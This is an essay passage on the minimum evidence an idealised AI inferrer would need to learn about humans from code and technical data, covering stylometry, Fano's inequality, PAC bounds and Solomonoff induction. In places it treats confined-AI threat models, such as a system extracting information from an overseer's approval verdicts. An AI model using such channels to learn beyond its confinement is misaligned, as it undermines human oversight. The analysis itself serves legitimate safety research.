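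An investigator who knows which tool the programmer used can recover much of the accuracy lost to obfuscation. Abuhamad and colleagues ran Tigress on their labelled examples as well, and then identified 93% of disguised files by 120 people. Caliskan and colleagues did the same for compiled programs, using a different obfuscator, and identified 88% of programs by 100 people. Deleting the names that remained after compilation reduced accuracy more, by about a quarter.

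Programmers can also disguise their code by imitating someone else's style. Brennan and Greenstadt found that hiding one's own style and copying another person's both drastically weakened attribution, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026). *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) reports that edits which preserve a program's meaning can also make attribution accuracy collapse. But *I still know it's you!* (2022) proves that no general procedure can guarantee that every program it rewrites will be anonymous among a given number of authors.

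A classifier can also fail because the true author isn't among the candidates, in which case it will name one of them anyway unless it can reject them all. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore rejected any answer that received less than 15% of the trees' votes. With 30 candidates, this rule rejected all 420 files by outsiders. It also rejected 6 of 150 files by the candidates themselves, including 4 that the classifier had attributed correctly. In the study by Choi and colleagues, the language models could answer that none of the candidates matched. When the true author was missing from half the trials, the best result was 88.5%, with only three candidates.

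### Can code reveal what a programmer is like?

Identifying a program's author tells an investigator about that person only if the investigator already knows something about them. A few researchers have tried to infer traits directly from code. *Do sociolinguistic variations exist in programming?*, a thesis on C++ programs, predicted programmers' gender with 71% accuracy. If the sample had equal numbers of men and women, and the classifier was equally good at recognizing both, its prediction would provide only about 0.13 bits of information per programmer. *Programmed differently?*, a study of 1,728 open-source Python projects, also found that style could predict gender. Men and women organized their files differently, but the study found no evidence that the quality of their code differed.

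Code also seems to reflect a programmer's experience. In the study by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, the stronger contestants were easier to identify and wrote longer programs. Those who solved 14 problems averaged 76 lines on the seven easier ones, while those who solved only seven problems averaged 68, a difference too small to reveal much about any one person. Rice, Ellert and colleagues (2014), in *Concept Vocabularies in Programmer Sociolects*, began to examine whether years of experience affect the names programmers choose. Names and comments would also be the natural place to look for a programmer's native language, since a French speaker may well call a total "somme".

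These classifiers also need labels. Researchers can train one to predict gender because they know what gender is and have information about the programmers. An inferrer with no concept of men and women could at most find two heavily overlapping styles, and it would have no way to connect them to bodies or social roles.

### Matching people and describing humanity

The same limit applies to stylometry as a whole. It matches a sample to labelled examples, and does not work out what a person, let alone a species, is like without them. A classifier can tell which of 1,600 contestants wrote a program because it has eight other programs by each of them, labelled with their names, and it would work equally well if each name were replaced with a random number.

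An inferrer with only unlabelled code might still group programs that seem to share an author, and conclude that the code came from many separate minds with stable habits and different levels of skill. That would be a contingent fact about humanity, since a species with a single collective mind might leave no such pattern.

However, stylometry is designed to find differences between people, while facts about humanity mostly concern what people have in common. If all the programmers in a sample share a habit, its information gain for identifying the author is zero, and the method used by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues discards it. To recognize such a habit as human, an inferrer would need either code by non-humans for comparison or a good theory of how other minds might program. The 9.5 bits in the table therefore can't be counted towards the bits needed to describe human psychology or a language.

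### Whose style does AI-written code carry?

*Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026), a study on detecting machine-generated code, points out that stylometry has usually assumed a human author. That assumption no longer holds at some companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its AI model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

AI models also have recognizable coding styles. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) trained classifiers to tell which language model had written a C program, and reported that they were accurate. But there are far fewer widely used models than programmers. Identifying one of eight equally likely models gives at most 3 bits of information, and those bits are about the model rather than the engineer using it. If a model's code did not depend on its user, it would carry no information about which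 engineer had asked for it. But engineers ask for different things and correct what they get, so the code probably carries some information about them.

A shift to AI-written code would probably remove traces of individual programmers much faster than traces of programmers in general, because models learn from human code and from whatever their developers reward in later training. For example, a model that has learned to name a loop's counter "i" will keep doing so even for engineers who have never written a loop.

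## How much evidence does any inferrer need at the least?

Some limits on inference follow from probability alone, so they set a minimum amount of evidence that both a person and an ideal inferrer need.

Yudkowsky concedes the simplest of these limits in *That Alien Message*: one more binary digit can't be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose that every remaining hypothesis makes a definite prediction about the next digit, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 have a total probability of p. If the digit is a 1, which has probability p, it removes the other 1 − p. If it is a 0, it removes p. The expected amount removed is

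p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If a binary digit has probability p of being 1, the share of the probability it is expected to remove is greatest when p is one half, where it equals one half. An unlikely digit can remove much more. If p is 1/1,024, a 1 would remove 99.9% of the probability, but a 0 is far more likely and would remove only 0.1%, so the expected share is about 0.2%.

A message of n binary digits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ equally likely candidates. Mollica and Piantadosi's figure for English, 12.5 million bits, would fit in a 1.6-megabyte file. Many software projects are larger than that, so file size alone rules out very little. Yudkowsky adds that a redundant message conveys no more than its compressed version. The minimum depends on how many of the compressed bits are about people.

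### Thinking harder about the same data

A very capable reasoner might seem able to make up for weak data by thinking about them for longer. The data-processing inequality limits how far this can go. Let V be the fact in question, Y the data and V̂ the reasoner's conclusion. Then

I(V; V̂) ≤ I(V; Y)

The conclusion carries no more information about the fact than the data do, because anyone who had the data could repeat the reasoning. Dalrymple's example of self-played Go is a case of this rule.

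The inequality holds only if the conclusion depends on the fact solely through the data, as Scarlett and Cevher (2019) explain in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*. Developers could break this condition by building knowledge of people into a system before it sees any data. A system could also obtain new data, as the astronomers at Parkes did when they tested their microwave ovens. An overseer who accepts or rejects designs also supplies data, at most one bit per verdict. A system could make the verdicts more informative by choosing its designs carefully, but it could not exceed that limit.

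A reasoner with limited computing power can still gain a lot from thinking. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. A short program can specify the rules and the training method, but what the trained system learned takes megabytes to store. They argue that standard information theory does not account for this kind of learning because it assumes unlimited computing power. They define new measures for observers with limited computing power, under which computation can create information.

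One of their experiments shows how much computing power it can take to extract information. They trained a language model to predict a row of 32 cells after four steps of a cellular automaton, with some of the starting cells hidden. The computing power needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model tested every possible setting of those cells against the results it had seen so far.

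These findings are consistent with the data-processing inequality. AlphaZero's megabytes describe good play, which the rules of chess already determine, and they contain no new facts about the people who play it.

### From bits to lines of code

Fano's inequality gave the number of bits behind a classifier's accuracy, and it can equally give the number needed to reach a chosen accuracy. Suppose there are M equally likely candidates and the reasoner names the wrong one with probability e. Checking whether the answer is right takes at most 1 bit, and correcting a wrong answer takes at most log₂ M bits more. The data must have supplied the rest of the original log₂ M bits of uncertainty:

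I(V; Y) ≥ (1 − e) log₂ M − 1

To apply this to code, suppose that each line carries 0.001 bits about the target. Suppose also that the lines are independent given the target, which means that someone who already knew the target could not use one line to predict another. Then n lines carry at most 0.001n bits in total. If the reasoner may be wrong 10% of the time, picking out one of 7,000 languages requires

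0.001n ≥ 0.9 × 12.77 − 1 = 10.5

so n must be at least about 10,500 lines. (The exact form of the inequality, which doesn't round the first step up to 1 bit, gives about 11,000.) Recovering all 12.5 million bits of an adult's English amounts to choosing among 2 to the power of 12.5 million candidates. The same calculation gives 11.25 million bits, or about 11 billion lines.

The figure of 0.001 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real rate. The minimum number of lines is inversely proportional to the rate, as the table shows.

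| Bits per line about the target | Lines to pick one of 7,000 languages | Lines to recover 12.5 million bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 million |
| 0.1 | 105 | 110 million |
| 0.001 | 10,500 | 11 billion |
| 0.00001 | 1 million | 1.1 trillion |

The ten Java projects that Hindle and colleagues studied contain about 15 million tokens, or 1.5 million lines at ten tokens a line. At 0.001 bits a line, they would carry at most 1,500 bits. This is over 100 times the minimum needed to pick a language from a list, but only about 1/8,000 of what an adult knows about English. It is close to Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 1,450 bits for the phonemes and syntax of English, though the bits in code might not be about phonemes or syntax.

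#### How far the assumptions matter

Real lines of code are statistically dependent. Programmers copy from one another, and a copied line adds little or no information, so the true minimum amount of evidence could be much higher. But dependence can also lower the minimum. An encrypted message and its key may each reveal nothing about the original text alone, yet together they reveal all of it. Two lines of code could also reveal more as a pair than the sum of what each reveals alone.

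Even then, the lines can't carry more information than their compressed length. Hindle and colleagues estimated about 2 bits per token for some Java code, so a line of ten tokens would hold about 20 bits. At that rate, 11.25 million bits would take at least 560,000 lines, even if every bit were about English.

The minimum also depends on the assumption that all candidates start out equally likely. A reasoner that began justifiably 90% sure that the programmers spoke English would reach the required accuracy without seeing any code. A prior that favours simple hypotheses, as in Solomonoff induction, would change the minimum too.

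The minimum is also lower if the reasoner doesn't have to get everything right. Scarlett and Cevher give a version of Fano's inequality for approximate answers. Suppose the 12.5 million bits are separate yes-or-no facts, and the reasoner may get a tenth of them wrong. Each possible set of answers then has about 2 to the power of 5.9 million others close enough to count as correct. The reasoner only has to find one that is close enough, which takes about 6.6 million bits. If it may still fail 10% of the time, it needs at least 6 billion lines that each provide 0.001 bits. Allowing a million or so mistakes reduces the minimum number of lines by less than half.

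### What more data can't settle

In all these calculations, a lower rate means that the reasoner needs more lines, and at a rate of zero no number of lines is enough. If every possible body of data is as likely under one hypothesis as under another, the reasoner's odds between the two never change. Dalrymple's condition requires this for all hypotheses about who built an AI, but even one such pair creates a gap in what the reasoner can learn. A slight difference in how likely the two hypotheses make the data would close that gap. If each line favoured the true hypothesis by an average of 0.001 bits, the reasoner could expect to go from even odds to 9 to 1 after about 3,200 lines.

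The sounds of words are probably the clearest example. Imagine a world just like this one, except that English speakers say "fire" for water and "water" for fire. Programmers there write the same programs but swap the two words in the code's names, comments and messages. If someone deletes the comments and replaces the names and messages with arbitrary strings, the code from the two worlds is identical. A reasoner that starts with even odds between the two worlds will still have even odds after reading a trillion lines of it.

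The same applies to other pairs of words and to any larger rearrangement. If every way of matching words to concepts would produce the same stripped code, the code supplies none of the 553,809 bits in Mollica and Piantadosi's lower bound for word meanings. The code would still contain the programming language's own words, such as "while" and "return". A reasoner could work out what these words do from how a program runs, but would have little evidence of how people pronounce them.

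Keeping the names helps only when the code treats the things they name differently. If code always treated students and spare parts alike, a reasoner could not tell which name meant which of the two, however many programs it read.

#### Are word sounds really arbitrary?

This argument would be weaker if meanings determined sounds, because a reasoner that worked out a concept could then guess the word for it. Pimentel, Roark and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Concept-specific Biases in Form-Meaning Associations*, tested this on lists of up to 100 basic words from 5,189 languages. They trained neural networks to predict each sound in a word from the sounds before it, and also gave some networks the word's meaning. They tested the networks on languages from a different part of the world than the training languages, so that related languages would not inflate the result.

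On average, a sound took 3.857 bits to predict, and knowing the word's meaning saved only 0.012 bits, or about 0.3%. For a word of five sounds, that is 0.06 bits out of 19. The average saving was statistically significant in only two of the four regions tested. The links were clearer for 26 of the 100 concepts. For example, words for "tongue" are more likely than chance to contain an "l", and words for "breast" an "m", possibly because of the shape of a baby's mouth or the sounds it makes while feeding.

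Links within a single language are stronger, as in "glisten", "gleam" and "glow". But Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) found in *Meaning to Form* that these are small too, and estimated in a later paper that they account for roughly 3% to 5% of the uncertainty in English, German and Dutch. A reasoner would need to know many of a language's words before it could use such patterns. Such links make the symmetry between possible vocabularies slightly imperfect, but stripped code would still leave nearly all of a vocabulary undecided.

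#### What real models lose without names

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured how removing names from code affects language models. When GPT-4o was given a program for the game Minesweeper, it recognized the game. After the names were replaced, it described the code line by line without identifying its purpose. Its score for summarizing a set of similar programs fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On contest programs, which mostly have short, generic names anyway, it fell only from 73.4 to 70.1.

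These results don't show how much information the names contained. Le and colleagues also asked models to predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names. Accuracy on the first attempt still fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one set of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the other. An ideal inferrer would have lost nothing on this task, so the models must have used names as a shortcut. Some of the fall in the summary scores may have the same cause. An ideal inferrer that already knew Minesweeper could recognize it from the rules in the code, but it could not learn from the code that English speakers call the hidden objects "mines".

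### Translating without a dictionary

If the names and comments remain, a reasoner might try to decipher them as a foreign language. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much text this takes when nobody has matching translations, as is the case for sperm whale communication.

In one of their models, a random fraction α of all possible texts is nonsense in both languages. "I died 3 times tomorrow" is their example of a text that speakers of any language would be unlikely to produce. The translator starts with a set of possible translation rules and rejects any rule that turns a real text into nonsense. Suppose a bad rule mistranslates a fraction e of texts. Each text exposes it with probability αe, so its chance of surviving m texts is about

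(1 − αe)ᵐ ≈ exp(−αem)

If there are R possible rules, ruling out all the bad ones takes roughly

m ≈ ln R / (αe)

texts. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a bound of this form. They also prove that for some sets of rules no method can do better by more than a constant factor, however much computing power it has.

Suppose the rules are all the ways of matching 40,000 words to 40,000 concepts. If a tenth of texts are nonsense and the translator may get a tenth of its translations wrong, the formula gives about 38 million texts, ignoring constant factors. With correct translations to learn from, the figure would be about 3.8 million. Learning without them therefore multiplies the number of texts needed by 1/α, which is only ten here.

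In this model, more text no longer guarantees a lower error once the translator has seen everything the language contains. Goldwasser and colleagues' second model shows where the remaining errors come from. It represents each language as a network of facts, such as which animals eat which. In their example, one of three Welsh sentences contains "siarc" twice, and only one of four English sentences repeats a noun: "sharks eat sharks". So "siarc" probably means "shark", and the translator can work out the other words from how they connect to it. But if two parts of the network have the same shape, the translator can't tell them apart even with unlimited text. Richer networks contain fewer such ambiguities, so a more complex language can be easier to translate.

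Both models assume that the translator already has a prior over plausible translations. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest getting one from a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, which a reasoner with only technical data would lack. Such a reasoner would still share some knowledge with human engineers, because the same physics applies to both, and a text about a bolt stronger than its material allows would be nonsense to either. That might be enough to translate "bolt" and "pressure". But for words like "embarrassment", the reasoner would have no good way to tell a plausible sentence from nonsense.

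### Learning a human judgement from examples

Learning theory gives another kind of minimum, which applies to learners that see labelled examples. For instance, a system might have to learn which requests people find rude from requests that people have labelled. A probably approximately correct (PAC) learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, have an error rate of at most ε, whichever candidate rule is true and however the examples are distributed. The VC dimension, d, measures the variety of candidate rules as the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible combination.

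Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, combines two older results to show that, when ε is at most 1/8 and δ at most 1/100, the number of examples must be at least the larger of

(d − 1) / (32ε) and ((1 − ε) / ε) × ln(1/δ)

For a 5% error rate, 99% confidence and a VC dimension of about a million, the first expression gives 625,000 examples and the second gives 88. Hanneke proved that an algorithm can match this minimum up to a constant factor.

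*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) shows that the first of these limits also comes from counting bits. In its proof, most examples are of one uninformative case, while a fraction 4ε are spread evenly over d other cases whose labels are set by independent coin tosses. Each example supplies at most 4ε bits on average. The learner needs about 0.19d bits to get enough of the labels right, so the number of examples must grow in proportion to d/ε.

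A learner can need more examples if none of its candidate rules is true, which might happen if its concepts don't match human ones. It can then only try to get within ε of the best rule it has. For some sets of rules, this takes a number of examples proportional to d/ε² even when every label is correct, according to a result that Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) describe in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. At ε = 5%, that is 20 times as many as d/ε, ignoring constants.

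PAC limits are for the worst case, so a reasoner whose prior favoured the true rule could need far fewer examples. But all of these figures assume that somebody has supplied the labels. Source code and engineering drawings seldom come with a record of which requests people found rude, and a million more drawings would not add any labelled examples to the 625,000.

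## What does Solomonoff induction guarantee an ideal inferrer?

Fano's inequality and the PAC limits set the minimum evidence that any reasoner needs, whereas a theorem about Solomonoff induction limits how badly one particular reasoner can do. Solomonoff induction, the usual mathematical model of an ideal inferrer, makes predictions by weighting every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and updating on the data. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 and published a first limit on its errors in 1978, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. Some advocates think it solves the philosophical problem of how past observations can justify predictions, but Sterkenburg (2026) disputes this in *Solomonoff Induction*.

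### From programs to predictions

Solomonoff induction treats all data as a string of binary digits and predicts each digit from the ones before it. Its hypotheses are computer programs that print such strings. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, which is the probability of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. No complete program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight of all programs at or below 1.

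Suppose a toy machine has only three programs:

| Output | Length | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| 000000... | 2 bits | 8/32 |
| 010101... | 3 bits | 4/32 |
| 011001100110... | 5 bits | 1/32 |

The first digit is a 0, which fits all three programs. Two of them print a 1 next, and their combined weight is 5/32 out of a total of 13/32, so the method gives a 1 a probability of 38%. The second digit is a 1, which eliminates the first program. The weights of the other two are in a ratio of 4 to 1, and the heavier one prints a 0 next, so the method gives a 0 a probability of 80%. The third digit is a 0, which leaves only the alternating program.

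The full method does the same with every program that its machine can run. If M(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x, the probability that the next digit is b is

M(b | x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

Some hypotheses leave part of the data to chance. A program can express such a hypothesis by computing a probability for each digit. The method then multiplies the program's weight by the probability the program gave to the digit that appeared, which is Bayes' rule, as in the parts catalogue example. Sterkenburg explains that the method leads to the same class of predictors whether its programs print digits or compute probabilities.

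### The limit on total error

Let μ be the true process behind the data, K(μ) its description length, and E an average over all the data that the process might produce. Then

Σ E[(M(0 | x) − μ(0 | x))²] ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K(μ)

where the sum runs over every digit, without end, and x stands for the digits before it. Each term is the squared difference between the probability that the method gives to a 0 and the true probability. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls the result celebrated. Some versions add a fixed constant to the right-hand side.

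The proof starts with the program for the true process, which has an initial weight of 2⁻ᴷ. The method therefore gives any string at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true process gives it. The surprise of a digit is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that a predictor gave it, so the method's total surprise over the whole string can exceed the true process's by at most K bits. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the method's expected surprise at a digit exceeds the true process's by d bits, the squared error there is at most (ln 2)/2 × d. Adding this up over all the digits gives the theorem.

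Since (ln 2)/2 is about 0.35, the total squared error for a law of 3,000 bits is at most about 1,040. For a source of ten million bits, a little less than Mollica and Piantadosi's figure for an adult's English, the limit is about 3.5 million. Dividing either limit by the square of a given error gives the maximum number of digits, on average, on which the method can be off by at least that much.

| Error in the probability | Law of 3,000 bits | Source of ten million bits |
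|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 4,200 digits | 14 million digits (1.7 megabytes) |
| 0.1 or more | 104,000 digits | 350 million digits (43 megabytes) |
| 0.01 or more | 10 million digits | 35 billion digits (4.3 gigabytes) |

An ideal inferrer could learn a simple physical law from a fairly small file, and could learn to predict a source as complicated as a language from data that would fit on a memory stick.

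The limit is even easier to see when the data involve no randomness. Suppose the method always guesses the digit to which it assigns the higher probability. Whenever it is wrong, the programs that predicted the wrong digit held at least half of the remaining weight, and they now drop out. The true program never drops out, and it began with a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so the total can't halve more than K times. So Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, put the limit at one mistake per bit of the shortest program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4 mistakes per bit from a theorem that also covers random data.

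#### What is the true process behind a body of code?

The theorem requires the true process to be computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish as saying that, as far as he knows, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians are. Applying the theorem to human code is also difficult because there is only one humanity and nobody can say what distribution its programs were drawn from.

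A second guarantee avoids both problems. Sterkenburg shows that the method's total surprise on any string, whatever produced it, exceeds that of any competing predictor by at most the competitor's length in bits. Suppose a program of ten million bits could predict the 15 million tokens in Hindle and colleagues' Java projects with an average surprise of 2 bits per token. Solomonoff induction would then average at most 2.7 bits, since the extra ten million bits come to about 0.7 per token. Over a body of code a thousand times larger, the extra surprise per token would be negligible.

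### Errors can come late

Both guarantees limit the total error, but neither determines when the errors occur. Suppose the ten-million-bit source produces a very long run of code and then letters between the programmers. If seven million of its bits affect only the letters, an inferrer cannot learn those bits from the code. It could predict a trillion digits of code almost perfectly and still accumulate up to 2.4 million units of squared error on the letters. A long record of accurate predictions on technical data therefore does not guarantee accurate predictions on the first data that come directly from people.

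*Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* studies the errors that remain after a given point. These errors depend on how much less probability the method assigns to the rest of the data than the true process does, given the data so far.

Even for a very regular string, Solomonoff induction's uncertainty shrinks unevenly. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) reports that, for a string that a program can print exactly, the error at digit t is below 1/t at all but a vanishing fraction of digits. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that the method also approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function. This is because some enormous numbers, such as 2 to the power of a trillion, have short descriptions, so a program that prints that many ones and then zeros is also short. The program keeps its weight until the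 switch to zeros, so the method must keep assigning some probability to a sudden change.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Solomonoff induction needs a reference machine, a universal computer whose programs serve as the hypotheses, but the theory does not specify which one. Any such machine can run a translator for any other, so changing machines lengthens a description by at most the length of the translator (the invariance theorem). Leike and Hutter note that the choice of machine therefore changes the number of prediction errors only by a constant.

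The constant can be large compared with the thing described. If the translator takes a million bits, the bound on errors rises from 1,040 to about 348,000 for the law of 3,000 bits, but by only 10% for the ten-million-bit source. Someone could even design a machine with no programs shorter than a million bits. A string of zeros would then take a million bits to describe, and the theorem would allow the method a million mistakes before requiring a correct prediction.

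Enough data will favor the true process despite a bad choice of machine, but a fixed amount may not. Sterkenburg points out that for any given string, two machines can assign probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Müller looked for a natural machine by seeking a stable set of weights over all machines, based on how easily each simulates the others, but Leike and Hutter report that no such set exists. Basing the machine on an everyday programming language would also build some of the language designers' habits into the prior.

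The consequences are worse for a system that acts. Leike and Hutter's main results concern AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a similar prior to choose its actions. They construct a prior that gives a high weight to a world in which any departure from one fixed way of behaving leads to zero reward forever. As long as the fixed behaviour earns a modest reward, the agent never departs from it and so never finds out that departing would not have this result. It still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but only those. Such an agent could therefore never run an experiment that would reveal something about people, even if it had every opportunity to do so.

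### No computer can run it

Calculating M exactly requires identifying every program that will eventually print the data seen so far. Some programs run forever without printing another digit, and no general procedure can identify them. A computer can add up the weights of the programs that have produced the data by a certain time, and this total rises towards M(x) as the programs run for longer. But the prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it may move towards the right answer and away again, and there is no way to calculate how close it is at any point.

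No algorithm can get around this. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a binary string in which each next digit is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or either digit if the probabilities are equal. The string is computable, because a short addition to the predictor's code generates it. But the predictor never assigns the correct digit a probability above one half. Every computable predictor therefore fails on some string that is simple to generate and that Solomonoff induction would learn.

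An ideal inferrer would have to finish an infinite calculation before each prediction, which even an arbitrarily fast computer could not do. Its guarantee is still useful as a benchmark, but it does not apply to real systems. Some researchers describe modern AI models as approximations of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg objects that any predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of reference machine, so one can infer very little from the description about how well a system will predict.

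### Predicting code without knowing its authors

The theorem is about predicting the next digits of the string that the inferrer sees. The inferrer can reach perfect prediction without learning facts about the authors that never affect those digits. For example, it can't tell from code with no names, comments or messages whether English speakers have swapped the words "fire" and "water".

Under Solomonoff's prior, the two possible worlds can start with unequal weights. If one world takes ten bits fewer to describe on the chosen machine, the inferrer favours it by 1,024 to 1 before seeing any data, and still does after a trillion lines of data. It would be confident without any evidence on the matter, and a different machine could make it equally confident of the opposite.

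The inferrer's leading hypothesis might not include any people. A program could predict Java from statistics about which token tends to follow which, and nothing in it would correspond to a programmer or a jury. Such a program might predict every token correctly and still imply nothing about how juries work. To learn more about the code's authors than their coding habits, the inferrer needs to give weight to hypotheses in which the code has authors.

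#### When only a few digits matter

Some facts about people affect the data in only a few places. For instance, a long file of computer logs might occasionally record whether a user found a request rude. The theorem limits the error over the whole file. If the rest of the file is complicated, that limit is too loose to guarantee anything about the few digits that record rudeness, even if the rule behind them is simple.

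Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, illustrate the problem with video files labelled as black-and-white or colour. The rule for telling them apart should be easy to learn, but any realistic process for producing films is probably very complex, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov doubt that "realistic process" has a clear meaning here. They prove an error bound that depends only on the rule. If a k-bit program can compute the label within a fixed time limit, the total squared error on the labels grows no faster than about k³, ignoring logarithmic factors and an unspecified constant. For a 1,000-bit rule, k³ is a billion, while the corresponding bound for a whole process described in 1,000 bits is about 350.

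For more general patterns in a string, the best limit they could prove grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, and they do not know whether a better one exists. They also show that the sum of the unsquared errors can grow without bound, though extremely slowly, even when every label is 0. An inferrer can therefore learn a simple human judgement from a complicated stream if the stream contains the labels, but the guarantee for those labels is far weaker than the one for the whole stream.

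### The dispute over bridge rules

A hypothesis that does include people might start from the laws of physics. To predict the digits of a file, it also needs a bridge rule, which specifies where in the universe the data come from and how to translate the physical state there into digits. For a Java file, this means picking out a particular disk on a particular planet and specifying which magnetic or electrical states count as a 1.

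Hutter (2009) argues in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* that a theory of the universe has no predictive power until it locates the observer. In Hutter's history of astronomy, the model with the Sun at the centre replaced a complicated system of circles upon circles with simpler laws, but it also made the Earth one of eight planets. Specifying which planet the observers live on takes just 3 bits, fewer than the simpler laws saved. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) states Hutter's general rule, which is to minimize the length of the theory plus the length of the observer's location. This rule extends the earlier argument about laws and an address to whatever the inferrer observes.

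Only a hypothesis's total length matters, so a shorter bridge rule can offset longer laws, or the reverse. For the bursts at the Parkes telescope, one hypothesis could combine a simple bridge rule, in which the telescope records only signals from the sky, with a strange law under which the sky emits bursts during office hours. Another could keep the ordinary laws and have a longer bridge rule, in which the telescope also picks up equipment nearby. Information about people would enter through this longer bridge rule. The same is true of code, because the laws of physics lead to a Java file only through a planet, a species and its programmers.

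#### Do they cost more than the laws?

People disagree about how long the bridge rules are in Yudkowsky's falling apple example. Critics say these rules make up most of a hypothesis's length. To explain three frames of video, a hypothesis would have to specify that there is a camera, that it is pointing at an apple, and that both are on a planet of a certain size. These details would take far more bits than the law of gravity. Since the inferrer counts every bit equally, it might settle on laws that are more complicated than the real ones but easier to connect to the pixels.

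Defenders guess that the known laws of physics fit into less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, and that a megabyte would be more than enough for the bridge rule. If so, the bridge rule could be a thousand times longer than the laws and still be short compared with a gigabyte of video. Nobody has written out a bridge rule to check, and a rule for code might be much longer than a rule for a camera.

Kosoy and Appel agree with the critics in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They observe that modern physics gives no observer a privileged position, so a hypothesis has to add bridge rules to the physical laws. They expect these rules to make the hypothesis considerably longer. The prior favors simplicity because the world is thought to follow simple laws, but the world no longer looks simple when described from one observer's position. Kosoy and Appel admit that the increase in length is comparatively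 low.

#### How fast could a simple universe gain weight?

The defenders reply that even a long bridge rule lowers a hypothesis's weight only once. Suppose that a hypothesis with physics and people in it is 8 million bits longer than a purely statistical one. Its initial weight is smaller by a factor of 2 to the power of 8 million. If it then predicts each line of code better by an average of 1 bit, the two hypotheses are equally likely after 8 million lines, and after another 20 lines the longer one is about a million times as likely as the other. If its advantage is only 0.001 bits a line, it needs 8 billion lines to catch up, and the ten Java projects that Hindle and colleagues studied have only a few million.

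A bridge rule could also be shorter than a list of coordinates. It could describe what to look for, such as a machine that stores text of a certain kind, and then pick one item from the results. If the universe has 10²⁴ stars and one in a billion has programmers, choosing the right star takes 50 bits instead of 80. The description adds some bits, but it only needs to be precise enough to narrow the search.

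The defenders also argue that any universe that produces source code probably has to contain someone to write it, and that the laws of our universe may not be much more complicated than the simplest laws that allow observers. If so, few simpler universes would be plausible alternatives to ours. Once the inferrer could tell that the data had an author, it would assign more probability to simple universes with authors, and it could then work out what authors in those universes are likely to be like.

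This argument works only if the longer hypothesis predicts code better, which is plausible for an ideal inferrer but unproved. A statistical program has to store each human habit separately, while a program that simulates people might derive many habits from a few facts about them. But if the bits that distinguish humans from other physically possible species never affect the code, the simulated authors will vary in exactly the respects the data leave open.

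Kosoy and Appel also object that, for many practical learning methods, the data required grow much faster than the length of the hypothesis, although they accept that Solomonoff induction makes few mistakes in learning a short bridge rule. One well-known method for choosing among uncertain options needs time proportional to the square of the uncertainty in bits to guarantee good performance. Their most extreme example is a system that has to guess a password and learns only whether each guess is right. A password of 33 binary digits takes 33 bits to describe, but finding it could take more than 8 billion guesses, because each wrong guess rules out only one possibility.

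## Do no-free-lunch theorems limit inference in a structured world?

Solomonoff induction can learn because it starts with a preference for simple hypotheses. No-free-lunch theorems cover the case where no such preference is justified. They show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged uniformly over every possible problem. Some readers conclude that general-purpose learning is impossible, but this follows only if the world, or the relevant part of it, resembles a random draw from all possible problems. One writer has used the theorems to argue that a confined AI could learn nothing about its surroundings, which requires the same assumption.

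### The two theorems

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the best-known theorem about learning from examples. Suppose there is a finite set of inputs, and an unknown function f gives each input a label. The learner sees the correct labels of some inputs, called the training data d, and has to guess the rest. Let C be the share of the unseen inputs that it gets wrong. If every possible function is equally likely, then for any training data and any two learning methods A and B,

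E(C | d, A) = E(C | d, B)

With two labels, both sides equal one half, so no method beats a coin toss. C excludes inputs in the training data, since a method could score well on those by memorizing them.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result about searching for the best option. A search algorithm tries candidates one at a time, never the same one twice, and sees the cost of each. Let y be the ordered list of costs it finds in its first m tries. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

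Σ P(y | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(y | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible cost function f. Any measure of success that depends only on y therefore has the same average for both algorithms. An algorithm that looks for low costs by moving towards high ones does as well, on average, as one that moves towards low ones.

### A case with three inputs

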